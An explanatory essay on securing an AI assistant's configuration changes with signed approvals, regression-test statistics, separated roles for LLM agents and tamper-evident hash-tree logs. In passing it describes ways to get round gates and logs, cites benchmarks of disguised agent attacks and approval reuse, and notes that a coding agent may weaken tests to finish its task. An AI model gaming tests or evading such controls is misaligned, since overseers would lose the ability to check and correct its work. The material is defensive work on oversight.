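Hashing only the system prompt would leave a large gap. Someone could raise the classifier threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 after approval, and the prompt's hash would still match. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this kind of gap occurs in ordinary software projects. In 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed something that an approved deployment or policy check would read. In 296 of them (55%), the approved file stayed the same. One repository accounts for 130 of those commits, but without it the share is still 44%.

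None of those commits was an attack. To show what an attacker could do, Hossen edited local copies of two of the projects. In one, changing a single line in a configuration file cut the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero without altering the approved policy file. Changes to a gate's own rules therefore have to go through the gate too.

The hash should also cover what a name points to. If the record lists "support-model-3" and someone puts different weights under that name, the record's text doesn't change. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ Closing the Supply Chain Gap in Kubernetes* gives this as a reason to verify software just before it runs, since a label can later point to something nobody reviewed. Alder Street's record should include a hash of the weights and the text of the extra returns paragraph, along with the model and flag names.

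Requiring approval of the whole record also helps with edits that are harmless separately but harmful together. If two engineers each start from version 41 and get approval for different changes, the combination is a third record with its own hash. Nobody has approved that record, so it has to go through the tests and approval again. This means more approvals. In Hossen's repositories, an approval that covered only the files a run reads would have needed renewing on about one commit in ten, while an approval of the entire repository would have lapsed at every commit. A company with thousands of configuration changes a day would need a separate record for each product.

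The approval gate itself should determine what belongs in the record. Hossen asked two coding agents to list and hash the files behind an approval. They computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 cases. But in 16 attempts at one cloud deployment, they chose five different sets of files, and two attempts left out every file describing the cloud resources. For a serving configuration, the safest source for this record is the list of settings the server actually loads.

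An approval can also end up authorizing something the approver never agreed to. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, addresses cases where a deployment's target changes after approval or someone copies an unused approval to another machine. It uses a pass that covers one exact action, expires soon and works once. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten existing programs that run AI agents. The action could change after a person had approved it in four of the eight programs where they could measure this.

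### Servers that refuse unsigned settings

A gate on the repository controls only changes that go through the repository. A database administrator at Alder Street could change the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 in the live database. The repository would still show version 41 with a clean review history, but the next customer's message would go through the weaker classifier. Someone with access to the flag console could raise the returns flag from 10% to 100%, giving the other 90% of customers new instructions without changing the repository. AWS lists manual edits in such consoles as a common reason why test and live systems diverge.

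To close these routes, the servers themselves have to check what they load. The gate produces a digital signature, a value computed from the record's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can make a valid one without the secret key. When a server receives a record, it should:

1. compute the record's hash itself;
2. check the gate's signature on that hash;
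3. check that the approval names this service, is still in date and isn't on a list of withdrawn versions;
4. load the record if all the checks pass, and otherwise keep the last good one and raise an alarm.

The administrator's edit now fails at the second step. He can still cause trouble by corrupting the record, but he can't weaken the classifier unnoticed. The signed record can include a permitted range for the flag, such as 0% to 25%, and the servers can ignore any value outside it.

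A server that has just started may have no last good record. Cloudflare decided for each of its services whether to keep running with reduced functions or to stop. Alder Street could reasonably keep running without the extra returns paragraph, but if the classifier settings are missing, it should pass customers to staff.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a company-wide check of this kind. By default, Google requires review of both the code and any configuration supplied at deployment. Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's machines, refuses to start a program that doesn't meet the rules for its service, even when the employee has permission to deploy it. A second check runs at least once a day and alerts the owners if a running program no longer complies. Services that don't handle sensitive data can have looser rules. The description, last updated in May 2024,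 covers settings supplied at deployment. A flag that a program reads while running needs a check at each read.

A signature proves only that the gate processed a record. In the Amazon Q case, the release process automatically included the intruder's code. If it had also automatically signed that code, the signature would have been valid. Anyone who can copy the secret key or alter the checking code on the servers can also bypass the check, but at most companies far fewer people should need that access than need to edit a database.

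Installing such a gate is also a risky change. Cloudflare's move to safer releases caused its February 2026 outage. An operator can start by having the servers log what they would have refused, then enforce the rule once the log shows no unexpected refusals.

### How small a decline a test gate can detect

The automatic tests have to separate a real decline from luck. Suppose version 41 handles 70% of test tasks correctly and version 42 handles only 67%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, at which two equally good versions would appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. The shop also has to choose the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a decline that is real. For 80% power, with independent trials of each version, the number of trials per version is

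$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p_1 = 0.70 and p_2 = 0.67, the bracket is 0.210 + 0.221 = 0.431, and the result is 7.84 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 trials for each version.

A suite with 200 trials per version would miss this decline about nine times in ten. It would reliably detect only a decline of about 13 points or more, such as from 70% to 57%. Even if both versions passed 140 of the 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 9 points worse to 9 points better. "No significant decline" is therefore a weak reason to release a version. With a stricter gate, the shop would set the largest decline it can accept and block the release until the results rule out anything worse.

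Giving both versions the same tasks makes the test more sensitive, because the tasks that both pass or both fail say nothing about which version is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, count only the tasks where one version passes and the other fails. When engineers modify a model to make it cheaper to run, that is typically about 10% of tasks. If f is this share and δ is the size of the decline, the number of tasks needed is roughly

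$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, f}{\delta^2}$$

If 10% of task results change (f = 0.10), the shop needs about 870 tasks to detect a 3-point decline. A prompt edit may change more results than that, and at f = 0.30 it would need about 2,600 tasks.

| Method | Trials per version | Chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 200 | 9% |
| Independent trials | 2,000 | 53% |
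| Independent trials | 3,750 | 80% |
| Same tasks, 10% of results differ | 200 | 27% |
| Same tasks, 10% of results differ | 870 | 80% |

With 200 shared tasks, a decline of this size would typically mean 13 tasks got worse and seven got better. Two equally good versions that differ on 20 tasks would produce a split at least that bad 13% of the time, so the shop couldn't conclude much from the decline.

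*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how little a small suite can gain from rewording its questions or asking them repeatedly. In one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the true standard error was three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as unrelated. Ten wordings of the same cracked-kettle complaint would also be related. In Miller's example, asking each question four times halves the variance, and even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, since that tests a different configuration from the one in use. NIST's *New Report* warns more generally that common ways of reporting benchmark results can fail to measure uncertainty accurately.

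Few small operators will run thousands of tasks for every edit. They can use a few hundred to catch large failures and rely on the gradual release for the rest. They should compare each version with both the last one and one from several months ago. Even a suite of 870 shared tasks has only about a 15% chance of detecting a one-point drop, so if ten edits each lowered the score by one point, eight or nine would probably pass.

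Testing is a poor substitute for a firm limit in the software when the shop can't accept an outcome at all. Even if 200 attempts to talk the assistant into a forbidden refund all fail, such attempts could still succeed about 1.5% of the time.

### A test of separated roles for AI agents

Separation of duties means that nobody can approve a sensitive action they proposed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a version of this rule for AI agents that can run commands and change files.

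Jing's design has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate with 17 fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, after rechecking the approval. An auditor regularly reviews the log. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. Each approval works once and covers a hash of the exact file that will run.

The benchmark had 313 cases. They included ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands, dangerous commands in disguise, attempts to alter or reuse an approval, and deliberately broken components. Jing compared eight setups. Four of them show how much each addition contributed on the 117 disguised attacks that could actually have run:

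| Setup | Disguised attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles, with a hash check before running | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The hash check raised the share of attacks on approvals that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, which supports tying each approval to the exact content approved. It made no difference to the block rate for disguised commands. The last row shows how much the results also depended on the sandbox, which limits what a program can access regardless of the gate's decision.

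These figures assume that a person approves every request the gate sends them, which is equivalent to letting the agent approve its own requests. An attentive person should do better. The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect (7.6%), but the simulation had not predicted success for any of those five, so the close match between the two percentages is partly luck.

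The main drawback was that the system refused six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The sandbox, rather than the policy rules, refused all six, because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked. Aligning the two better could probably prevent many of these refusals. The gate itself added about 4 to 6 milliseconds when the log was empty. With 50,000 log entries, finding an old approval took 676 milliseconds, which a better search cut to 228. When several processes wrote to the log at once, the log lost between 10% and 31% of the records. A lock that makes the processes take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

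Jing found four faults in the system by running the benchmark, and none by reviewing the design. One let an attacker use the same approval twice. Another let an attacker swap the file after approval, and in two of seven attempts the swapped file deleted a decoy. Alder Street could run a similar test in an afternoon by approving a version, changing one value and seeing whether the servers refuse the changed version.

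The study has one author, used one computer and included no edits to prompts, so its percentages won't apply to a configuration gate. A configuration gate will probably have the same faults, because it also has to issue approvals, check them and use them up.

### When AI writes and reviews the changes

AI agents can propose changes faster than people can read them. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite a project in which one developer submitted as many agent-written changes in three days as they had submitted without an agent in the previous three years. They also cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Reviewers under that pressure can easily approve changes without reading them. Agents can add to the pressure by making many approval requests. Pollishetty and Cargill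 found no limit on these requests within a run in any of the seven agent programs where they could test for one.

AI review is cheap. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written code changes, at an average cost of between a quarter of a cent and 12 cents per review. But every setting accepted at least 45% of the changes the researchers had labelled wrong. The labels may be too strict, since for 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, the best reviewer would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. That improvement is well worth 12 cents per review, but it doesn't justify removing the other checks.

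A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 45% of bad changes and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. If they miss the same changes, the figure stays at 45%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found in an experiment with planted errors that pairing two different models caught more than using one model twice, though the second model may just have been a better reviewer.

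Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that reviewers also need something outside the code to compare it with. In a small experiment, four AI reviewers all missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run, while a written test of the rule caught it. The comparison unfairly favoured the written test, because its writer knew where the bug was, but the argument still applies to Alder Street. A model could notice that £600 and £60 disagree, but if both numbers were £600, only someone who knew the refund policy could tell that they were wrong. The shop should put the policy into the validator and the tests.

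Separation of duties also needs a stricter definition when agents are involved. If an engineer's coding agent writes version 42 and her review agent approves it, the two accounts differ but one person controls both. The gate should trace each agent to the person responsible for it and require two different people for risky changes. Cloudflare uses AI review sensibly. When its AI reviewer finds a possible breach of the company's engineering rules, a person has to do an extra review, and if the AI misses something, the normal checks still apply.

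### Urgent fixes and the emergency path

The strongest practical objection to gates is delay. If the assistant is giving customers dangerous advice about a gas cooker, nobody wants to wait eight days. But few edits need the full process, and Alder Street can grade them:

| Edit | Checks before full release |
|---|---|
| Move the returns flag within its approved range | Software checks the range |
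| Lower the refund limit, or lower the classifier threshold to no less than 0.60 | One person releases it at once, and a second reviews it within a day |
| Change the system prompt | Tests, another person's approval and one day at 5% of traffic |
| Raise the refund limit or the classifier threshold, or add a tool | Tests, approval from the setting's owner and eight days at 5% |

This treats edits that tighten a control differently from edits that loosen one, because customers usually complain about a mistaken tightening, while a mistaken loosening may do harm that nobody reports. The fast route still needs a minimum threshold, since at 0.01 the classifier would block the cracked-kettle message, which scored 0.02, along with nearly everything else. Software can detect which way a number has moved, but it can't reliably determine whether a sentence in a prompt tightens or loosens anything.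 For instance, xAI's February 2025 line about misinformation might have looked like a restriction. New prompt text should therefore go through the slower route unless someone declares an emergency.

Operators can also test and sign alternative versions in advance. Alder Street could prepare one version without the refund tool and another that passes every safety question to staff, then switch to either in seconds. *ZeroGate* similarly prepares approvals for single actions early, which works only if someone knows in time what the action will be. Going back to version 41 needs no new approval either, unless version 42 fixed a security problem. In that case, the shop should add version 41 to the list of withdrawn versions so that nobody restores the problem in a hurry.

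Some emergencies will still need text that nobody has prepared. Google lets developers override its check in an emergency if they give a justification. The system logs the details with a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar override for customers, which is recorded in the audit log. Software enforces the justification and the alert, but whether anyone reads them depends on policy, unless the system blocks that team's next ordinary release until someone has closed the review.

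Every exception should have an expiry date that software enforces. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months because of a flag. If the flag had expired every 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about ten times and could have asked each time why it was on. When a loosened control expires, the server should return to the stricter setting, but an emergency restriction should stay in place past its expiry date until someone reviews it, because the original danger might otherwise return when nobody is watching.

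### Bad changes that pass every check

Two people who agree on a harmful change can pass any gate that requires two people. Jing left collusion between agents out of the study. A third approver from another department makes collusion harder, and the audit log will at least contain their names. Colleagues who approve each other's work without reading it are probably a more common problem. The gate can't distinguish their approvals from careful ones. An operator can look for long changes that someone approved within seconds, or occasionally plant a harmless flaw to see who notices.

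Tests can miss the harm a change does. The Claude Code length limits passed weeks of testing because the suite didn't measure what the limits damaged. An author can also weaken a test in the same change that the test would have blocked, and a coding agent may do this to finish its task. The gate should run the existing tests against the new settings and treat any edit to the tests as a separate change with its own approval.

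The whole-record hash covers combinations of settings within one record, but an assistant also depends on things outside that record. A vendor may update its classifiers, another team may change the text of the returns page that the assistant reads, or someone may use an off switch for the first time and trigger an old bug in the code. Version 42 could therefore pass every step on Monday and give worse answers on Thursday, even though its hash is unchanged and its signature is still valid.

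## How a log can be made to reveal tampering

When a bad change passes every check, investigators have to work out what changed and who approved it. At Alder Street Appliances, they would look in the audit log. Suppose that log is an ordinary database table with one row per edit. The database administrator can alter any row with a single command and leave no sign of the change in the table. Revoking his write permission helps little if he can restore it himself.

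Suppose also that he once raised the classifier threshold to 0.99, that abusive messages then reached the model, and that he now wants the log to show 0.81. Most of the protections below would let someone else discover that he had altered the row, but would not stop him from altering it.

### A chain of hashes

The shop can store a hash beside each entry and calculate it from that entry and the hash before it:

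$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here e_i is entry number i and H is the hash function. Real hashes are often 64 characters long, so this example uses a three-digit toy version. Each hash is the last three digits of the sum of 37 times the previous hash and 11 times the setting's new value, written as a whole number. The chain starts from 0. For the second entry, the previous hash is 660 and the new value is 99, so 37 × 660 + 11 × 99 = 25,509 and the hash is 509.

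| Entry | Edit | Number used | Original hash | Hash after changing entry 2 to 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund limit to £60 | 60 | 660 | 660 |
| 2 | Classifier threshold to 0.99 | 99 | 509 | 311 |
| 3 | Returns flag to 25% | 25 | 108 | 782 |
| 4 | Temperature to 0.70 | 70 | 766 | 704 |

A real entry would also contain the author, the approver and the time, and the hash would cover all of them.

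If the administrator changes 0.99 to 0.81 but does not change the hashes, the check fails at entry 2, where the calculation gives 311 but the table contains 509. If he then replaces 509 with 311, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its hash should now be 782 but the table contains 108. To pass the check, he has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

A short program can do that in well under a second, since the calculation uses no secret. Once the table contains 311, 782 and 704, it passes every check. A hash chain kept on one machine therefore reveals accidents and careless tampering, but an administrator who understands the chain can alter the log without being detected.

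Someone who alters the log can't hide the change if a copy of a recent hash is kept where he can't reach it. If the finance manager wrote down 766 on Friday and finds 704 on Monday, she knows somebody has changed at least one of the four entries. One hash is enough because it depends on every entry before it. She can't use it to work out which entry changed or what the original was, so she also needs an old copy of the log.

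The outside copy can be as simple as a printout. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record of an attack.

Such a copy protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. If the finance manager notes the hash once a week, the administrator has up to a week to rewrite a new entry. Alder Street makes few edits, so it could email her the latest hash after each one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) shows that a chain alone doesn't protect its last entry. The researchers built a log for AI agents in which each entry stores the hash of the previous one, then tested edits and deletions at ten positions among 10,000 entries. Checking the chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten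 deletions. Both times it missed the change to the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

### Keys that the machine erases

Frequent outside copies are hard to arrange for a machine that is often offline. Schneier and Kelsey had devices such as electronic wallets in mind, which contact a bank's computers only occasionally. In their design, the logging machine gives each entry a tag that it can't recreate later. The tag is a message authentication code (MAC), a value that only someone with a secret key can calculate. Leaving out the encryption that the design also includes, the machine does the following for entry j:

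1. It extends the hash chain to get h_j.
2. It calculates the tag from h_j and the current key, A_j.
3. It hashes A_j to get the next key, A_(j+1), and erases A_j.

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, A_1. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only A_4, which he can use to write false entries from then on. To alter entry 2, he would need to make a new tag with A_2. That key is no longer on the machine, and he can't feasibly work it out from A_4 because he would have to reverse a hash function. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from A_1 and check all the tags.

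Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this kind of protection for audit logs. They also describe an attack on the way Schneier and Kelsey's auditors check a log that is still on the logging machine. The auditor sends the trusted machine only the last hash and the last tag, because the last hash covers everything before it. But an intruder who has A_4 can alter entry 2, recalculate the hashes and put a genuine tag on entry 4. The last tag passes, even though the tags on entries 2 and 3 no longer match their new hashes. The trusted machine will discover the change once it has the whole log and checks every tag. For a configuration log with a few thousand entries, it might as well do this each time.

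The machine also has to erase its old keys completely. An intruder who found A_2 in a nightly backup could forge entry 2 and everything after it. The bigger limitation is that the design assumes the machine can be trusted until the break-in. Alder Street's administrator could have copied A_1 when he installed the log, and with that key he could forge any entry. Erasing keys therefore protects much better against an outsider who breaks in later than against the people who run the log.

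### Hash trees and short proofs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat the log's operator as untrusted from the first entry and let auditors demand two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is still in the log. A consistency proof shows that the current log still contains every entry from an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. A hash tree makes both proofs short, whereas a hash chain requires an auditor to go through every entry in between.

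Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, uses almost the same tree. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the first specification, RFC 6962, in 2013. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, replaced it.

For a log of eight edits, the software hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together until only one hash, the root, remains:

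```
                      root
              /                  \
         H1234                    H5678
        /     \                  /     \
     H12       H34            H56       H78
    /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4        H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Certificate Transparency puts a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

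Suppose an auditor has entry 3 and the root, and asks for an inclusion proof. The operator sends her H4, H12 and H5678. She then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get H3;
2. hashes H3 with H4 to get H34;
3. hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234;
4. hashes H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 3 is in the log exactly as she has it.

For a consistency proof, suppose she saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator now sends her H1234, H56 and H78. She hashes the first two and should get the old root. She then hashes H56 with H78, hashes H1234 with the result, and should get the new root. Both calculations use the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. If the administrator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and he could not feasibly find substitute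 hashes that produce both roots.

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and a tree with n entries has log₂ n levels, rounded up. For a million entries, that is at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might require 800 MB of data for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, whereas their prototype's proof takes 3 KB.

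Alder Street's configuration log will never be that long. At ten edits a day, it would have 36,500 entries after ten years, and their hashes would take up little more than a megabyte. A tree would be more useful for the request log, which would reach a million entries in about 500 days at 2,000 conversations a day.

A tree also lets the shop show a regulator one configuration edit without revealing the others. But the proof for entry 3 includes H4, the hash of entry 4. If entry 4 could only be one of a hundred flag percentages, the regulator could hash each possibility until one matched. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

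An operator can also keep sensitive text out of the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys whose log contains only hashes, while an ordinary database holds the keys. Alder Street could do the same with its system prompts. It would have to save each prompt before logging its hash, because an auditor can't distinguish a prompt the shop lost from one it is hiding.

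### Different logs for different readers

The operator signs each new root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head, which newer designs often call a checkpoint. The signature prevents the operator from later denying that it issued that root. An auditor who holds two signed tree heads that can't belong to the same log has evidence that will convince other people.

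But if Alder Street's administrator controls the signing key, he can keep two logs. Entry 1 is the same in both. Entry 2 raises the threshold to 0.99 in the log he shows the servers and to 0.81 in the log he shows the auditor. He adds every later edit to both logs and signs tree heads for each. The inclusion and consistency proofs are all valid because he never changes an old entry in either log. The auditor can discover this split view only by comparing her tree heads with the ones the servers received.

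Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can evade their checks in this way, so users have to trust each operator. They mention that users could compare tree heads, a technique known as gossip, but do not specify how. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten split logs, neither the hash chain nor the tree revealed any of them, but checking each log against roots the operator had already published elsewhere revealed all ten.

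### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that compares a log's tree heads over time, so that individual readers don't have to find each other. The procedure is short:

1. The operator sends the witness a new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last one that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, adds its own signature and stores the new tree head in place of the old one.
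3. Servers and auditors accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so Alder Street could use its accountants or hosting company as the witness without showing them any prompts. Mih (2026) proposes a common format for this arrangement, in which an operator keeps its own log and sends only tree heads to outsiders.

One witness is enough to check that a log only grows, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, but detecting split views takes several. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source transparency log project, explains why. A witness's signature means that the operator has not shown that witness a contradictory log. Another witness may have seen a different log, and a witness signing a log for the first time has nothing to compare it with.

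The servers and the auditor therefore need witnesses in common. Suppose there are n witnesses, the servers require signatures from k of them and the auditor requires signatures from m. The number of witnesses that must have signed for both is at least

$$k + m - n$$

An honest witness won't sign two contradictory logs, so a split view can succeed only if every witness shared by the two groups is dishonest. If k + m is no larger than n, the groups may share no witnesses. Another Sigsum message describes that case, in which the operator shows each group a completely different tree and nobody notices.

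| Witnesses | Servers require | Auditor requires | In common, at least | Dishonest witnesses the log can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from all three witnesses gives good protection, but one offline witness can then block every release. Requiring four out of five withstands the same number of dishonest witnesses and still works when one is offline. Valsorda gives the last row as a warning, because an operator who accepts any three of ten signatures has to show auditors at least eight.

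His own directory requires two signatures out of three, and his organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, its witness could sign one log with the first outside witness and a contradictory log with the second. This would be discovered only if someone compared what the two outside witnesses had signed. The arrangement is acceptable for a demonstration, but an operator that wants to convince sceptics should not count its own witness towards the required signatures.

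Independence between witnesses matters more than the number of machines. Transparency.dev reports 15 deployed ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated computers that trusted people look after in different places. But one team, TrustFabric, operates the network and puts its reputation behind every device. Transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to run witnesses.

An operator can also deceive an auditor without splitting the log, by repeatedly sending her an old tree head. Suppose the log has eight entries and the servers have the current tree head, but the auditor keeps receiving one that covers only six entries and has valid signatures. She cannot see entries 7 and 8, and she has no contradiction to point to later because both tree heads belong to the same log. Sigsum (2021) proposes that witnesses check the time on each tree head and that auditors reject old ones. The operator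 then has to issue new tree heads regularly, even when there are no new entries. Valsorda's directory issues one every day. His first version lacked the auditor's check, which took about 15 lines of code to add.

Each protection depends on different assumptions:

| Protection | What it can reveal | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with an outside copy | Changes to entries older than the copy | The holder is honest, keeps the copy safe and compares it |
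| Erased keys | Changes to entries from before a break-in | The machine was honest until then and really erased its keys, and the trusted machine kept the first key secret |
| Hash tree with signed tree heads | Changes between two tree heads that one auditor has seen | She kept the earlier one, and she got the operator's public key from a reliable source |
| Witnesses | Different logs for different readers | At least one honest witness signs for both readers |
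| Times checked by witnesses | Old tree heads presented as current | Witnesses' clocks are roughly right, and auditors reject old tree heads |

All of them also require a sound hash function, and most require signatures that nobody can forge. Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1 as one option for the hash function, but researchers have since found different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A Certificate Transparency log can't change its hash function, so if that function is broken, the operator would have to freeze the log and start a new one. Alder Street could make the old log's last tree head the first entry of the new log.

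### Edits that never reach the log

A hash tree protects only the entries added to it. If someone changes the live threshold without writing to the log, every proof will still be valid. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for instance, had no classifier log, so a hash tree would have had no entries to protect. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their own system protects recorded events but can't show that every event was recorded.

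*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes logging software that returns a signed receipt for each decision it records. If Alder Street's release tool kept such receipts, the engineer could later demand the matching entry, and a missing entry would be evidence against the log's operator. Receipts would not help with an edit that bypassed the release tool, because nobody would have a receipt for it.

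The stronger remedy is to make the servers refuse settings that aren't in the log. Certificate Transparency has the same goal for browsers, which would reject any certificate without evidence that it was logged. Alder Street's servers already check the gate's signature before they load a record. They could also require an inclusion proof and a recent tree head with enough witness signatures. The administrator could still put 0.99 into the database, but the servers would ignore it unless he also put it in the log, where the auditor could see it.

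To avoid delaying websites, the operator of a certificate log can return a signed promise to add a certificate within a fixed period. But Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can then be in use for up to twice that period before auditors can see it. A team that makes ten edits a day doesn't need such promises, because its servers can wait until each edit is in the log.

This check fails if someone replaces the software that performs it. As future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software a machine has loaded. An outsider could then confirm that the program recording every action is the published version. They note that a stolen attestation key would defeat attestation.

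### Entries that were false from the start

A hash can reveal later changes to a log entry, whether or not the entry was true when it was written. Schneier and Kelsey observe that once an intruder controls a machine, it will write whatever he wants into its log. Entries can also be false without anyone intending it, as when a coding agent's edits are logged under an engineer's name.

The shop can make log entries harder to fake by requiring more than one party to contribute to each. Anyone who can write to the log can put the finance manager's name in an "approved by" column, but the administrator can't forge her approval if she has to sign the hash of version 42 with a key on her own device. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this kind of signature, tied to the exact action, for real deployments. The signature shows that her key was used to approve version 42, though she may not have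 read it.

An administrator might also backdate an entry, for example by adding an approval today and dating it last Monday. To counter this, Schneier and Kelsey have machines exchange their latest chain hashes and write them into each other's logs. Suppose the code repository's log recorded the configuration log's hash on Tuesday. Inserting a new approval before that point in the configuration log would change the hash, so it would no longer match the recorded copy. To hide the change, the administrator would have to rewrite both logs, and a third machine may have recorded hashes from either of them.

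### A log with its end cut off

An intruder usually wants to remove the most recent entries because they record his actions. Cutting off the end of a log is also easier than altering the middle, because the shorter log is still valid. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) lists this kind of truncation among the things its prototype's hash-chained record does not detect.

Erasing keys doesn't expose every deletion. Schneier and Kelsey say the trusted machine will notice missing entries the next time the two machines communicate. Ma and Tsudik object that it doesn't know how many entries to expect, so it can't tell a shortened log from one with little activity. The outcome depends on whether logging continues after the deletion. If the intruder removes entries 3 and 4 and the machine keeps logging, its next entry needs a tag made with A_3, which the machine has erased, so the trusted machine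 will find that the tag is wrong. If the log stops after entry 2, the remaining tags are all correct and the trusted machine finds no error.

If empty entries were added at regular intervals, a gap would show that something was missing. Ma and Tsudik consider a fixed rate of logging impractical for busy systems whose events arrive irregularly. It is practical for a configuration log, because one empty entry an hour adds only 8,760 entries a year.

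Ma and Tsudik's own solution is to combine all the tags into one running tag and erase the separate ones. To cut off the last two entries, an intruder would have to remove their tags from the running tag, which he can't feasibly do without knowing them. The disadvantage is that checking one entry requires checking all of them. They also describe a variant that keeps the separate tags, but it needs extra protection to stop an intruder from combining some of them into a running tag for a shorter log.

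An intruder can still restore an old backup of the entire log, including the running tag that was correct at the time. Beshane says his system can't detect this attack, and no check that uses only the restored machine could. A witness can, because it has stored a later tree head and the operator can't prove that the shorter log extends it. The witness can't detect the loss of entries added since it last signed, so the shop should ask for a signature after every edit.

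### Logs that nobody checks

Crosby and Wallach state the last requirement as "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." An operator who knows that nobody will ever examine a particular entry or tree head can alter it without being caught. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor can't be corrupted, and that whoever submits an entry immediately passes the resulting tree head on to auditors. Auditors can share the work as long as each tree head is examined by at least one of them.

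Software can do that part without human help, but it can't judge whether an edit was a good idea. Certificate logs have the same limit, so a website's owner has to check them for certificates she never requested. Alder Street could similarly email the returns manager about every entry that changes the refund limit. She can notice that she never asked for a £600 limit without knowing what a hash is. The shop should also test that its alarms reach someone, for example by giving the auditor's software an altered copy of the log once a month.

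An operator should build these checks along with the log. Valsorda compares a log without monitoring to backups that nobody can restore, so his tool has a command that lists every key ever logged for an email address.

### Storage that forbids deletion

This mathematics doesn't stop the administrator from deleting the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Today, many write-once products are ordinary disks with software that blocks anyone from deleting or overwriting a file before a set date. Someone with full control of that software, or with physical access to the disks, may still be able to destroy the records. Crosby and Wallach object in their slides that such products are secure only if they work correctly, and instead want the log's operator to prove that it has behaved correctly.

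Write-once storage and hashes make up for each other's weaknesses. When the finance manager finds 704 instead of 766, she can tell from the hash only that something has changed. A write-once copy shows that entry 2 originally contained 0.99. Write-once storage doesn't stop the administrator from storing a false log beside the real one and giving the auditor the false one, but a tree head signed by witnesses identifies the real log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Alder Street should keep that storage in an account that its database administrator can't open.

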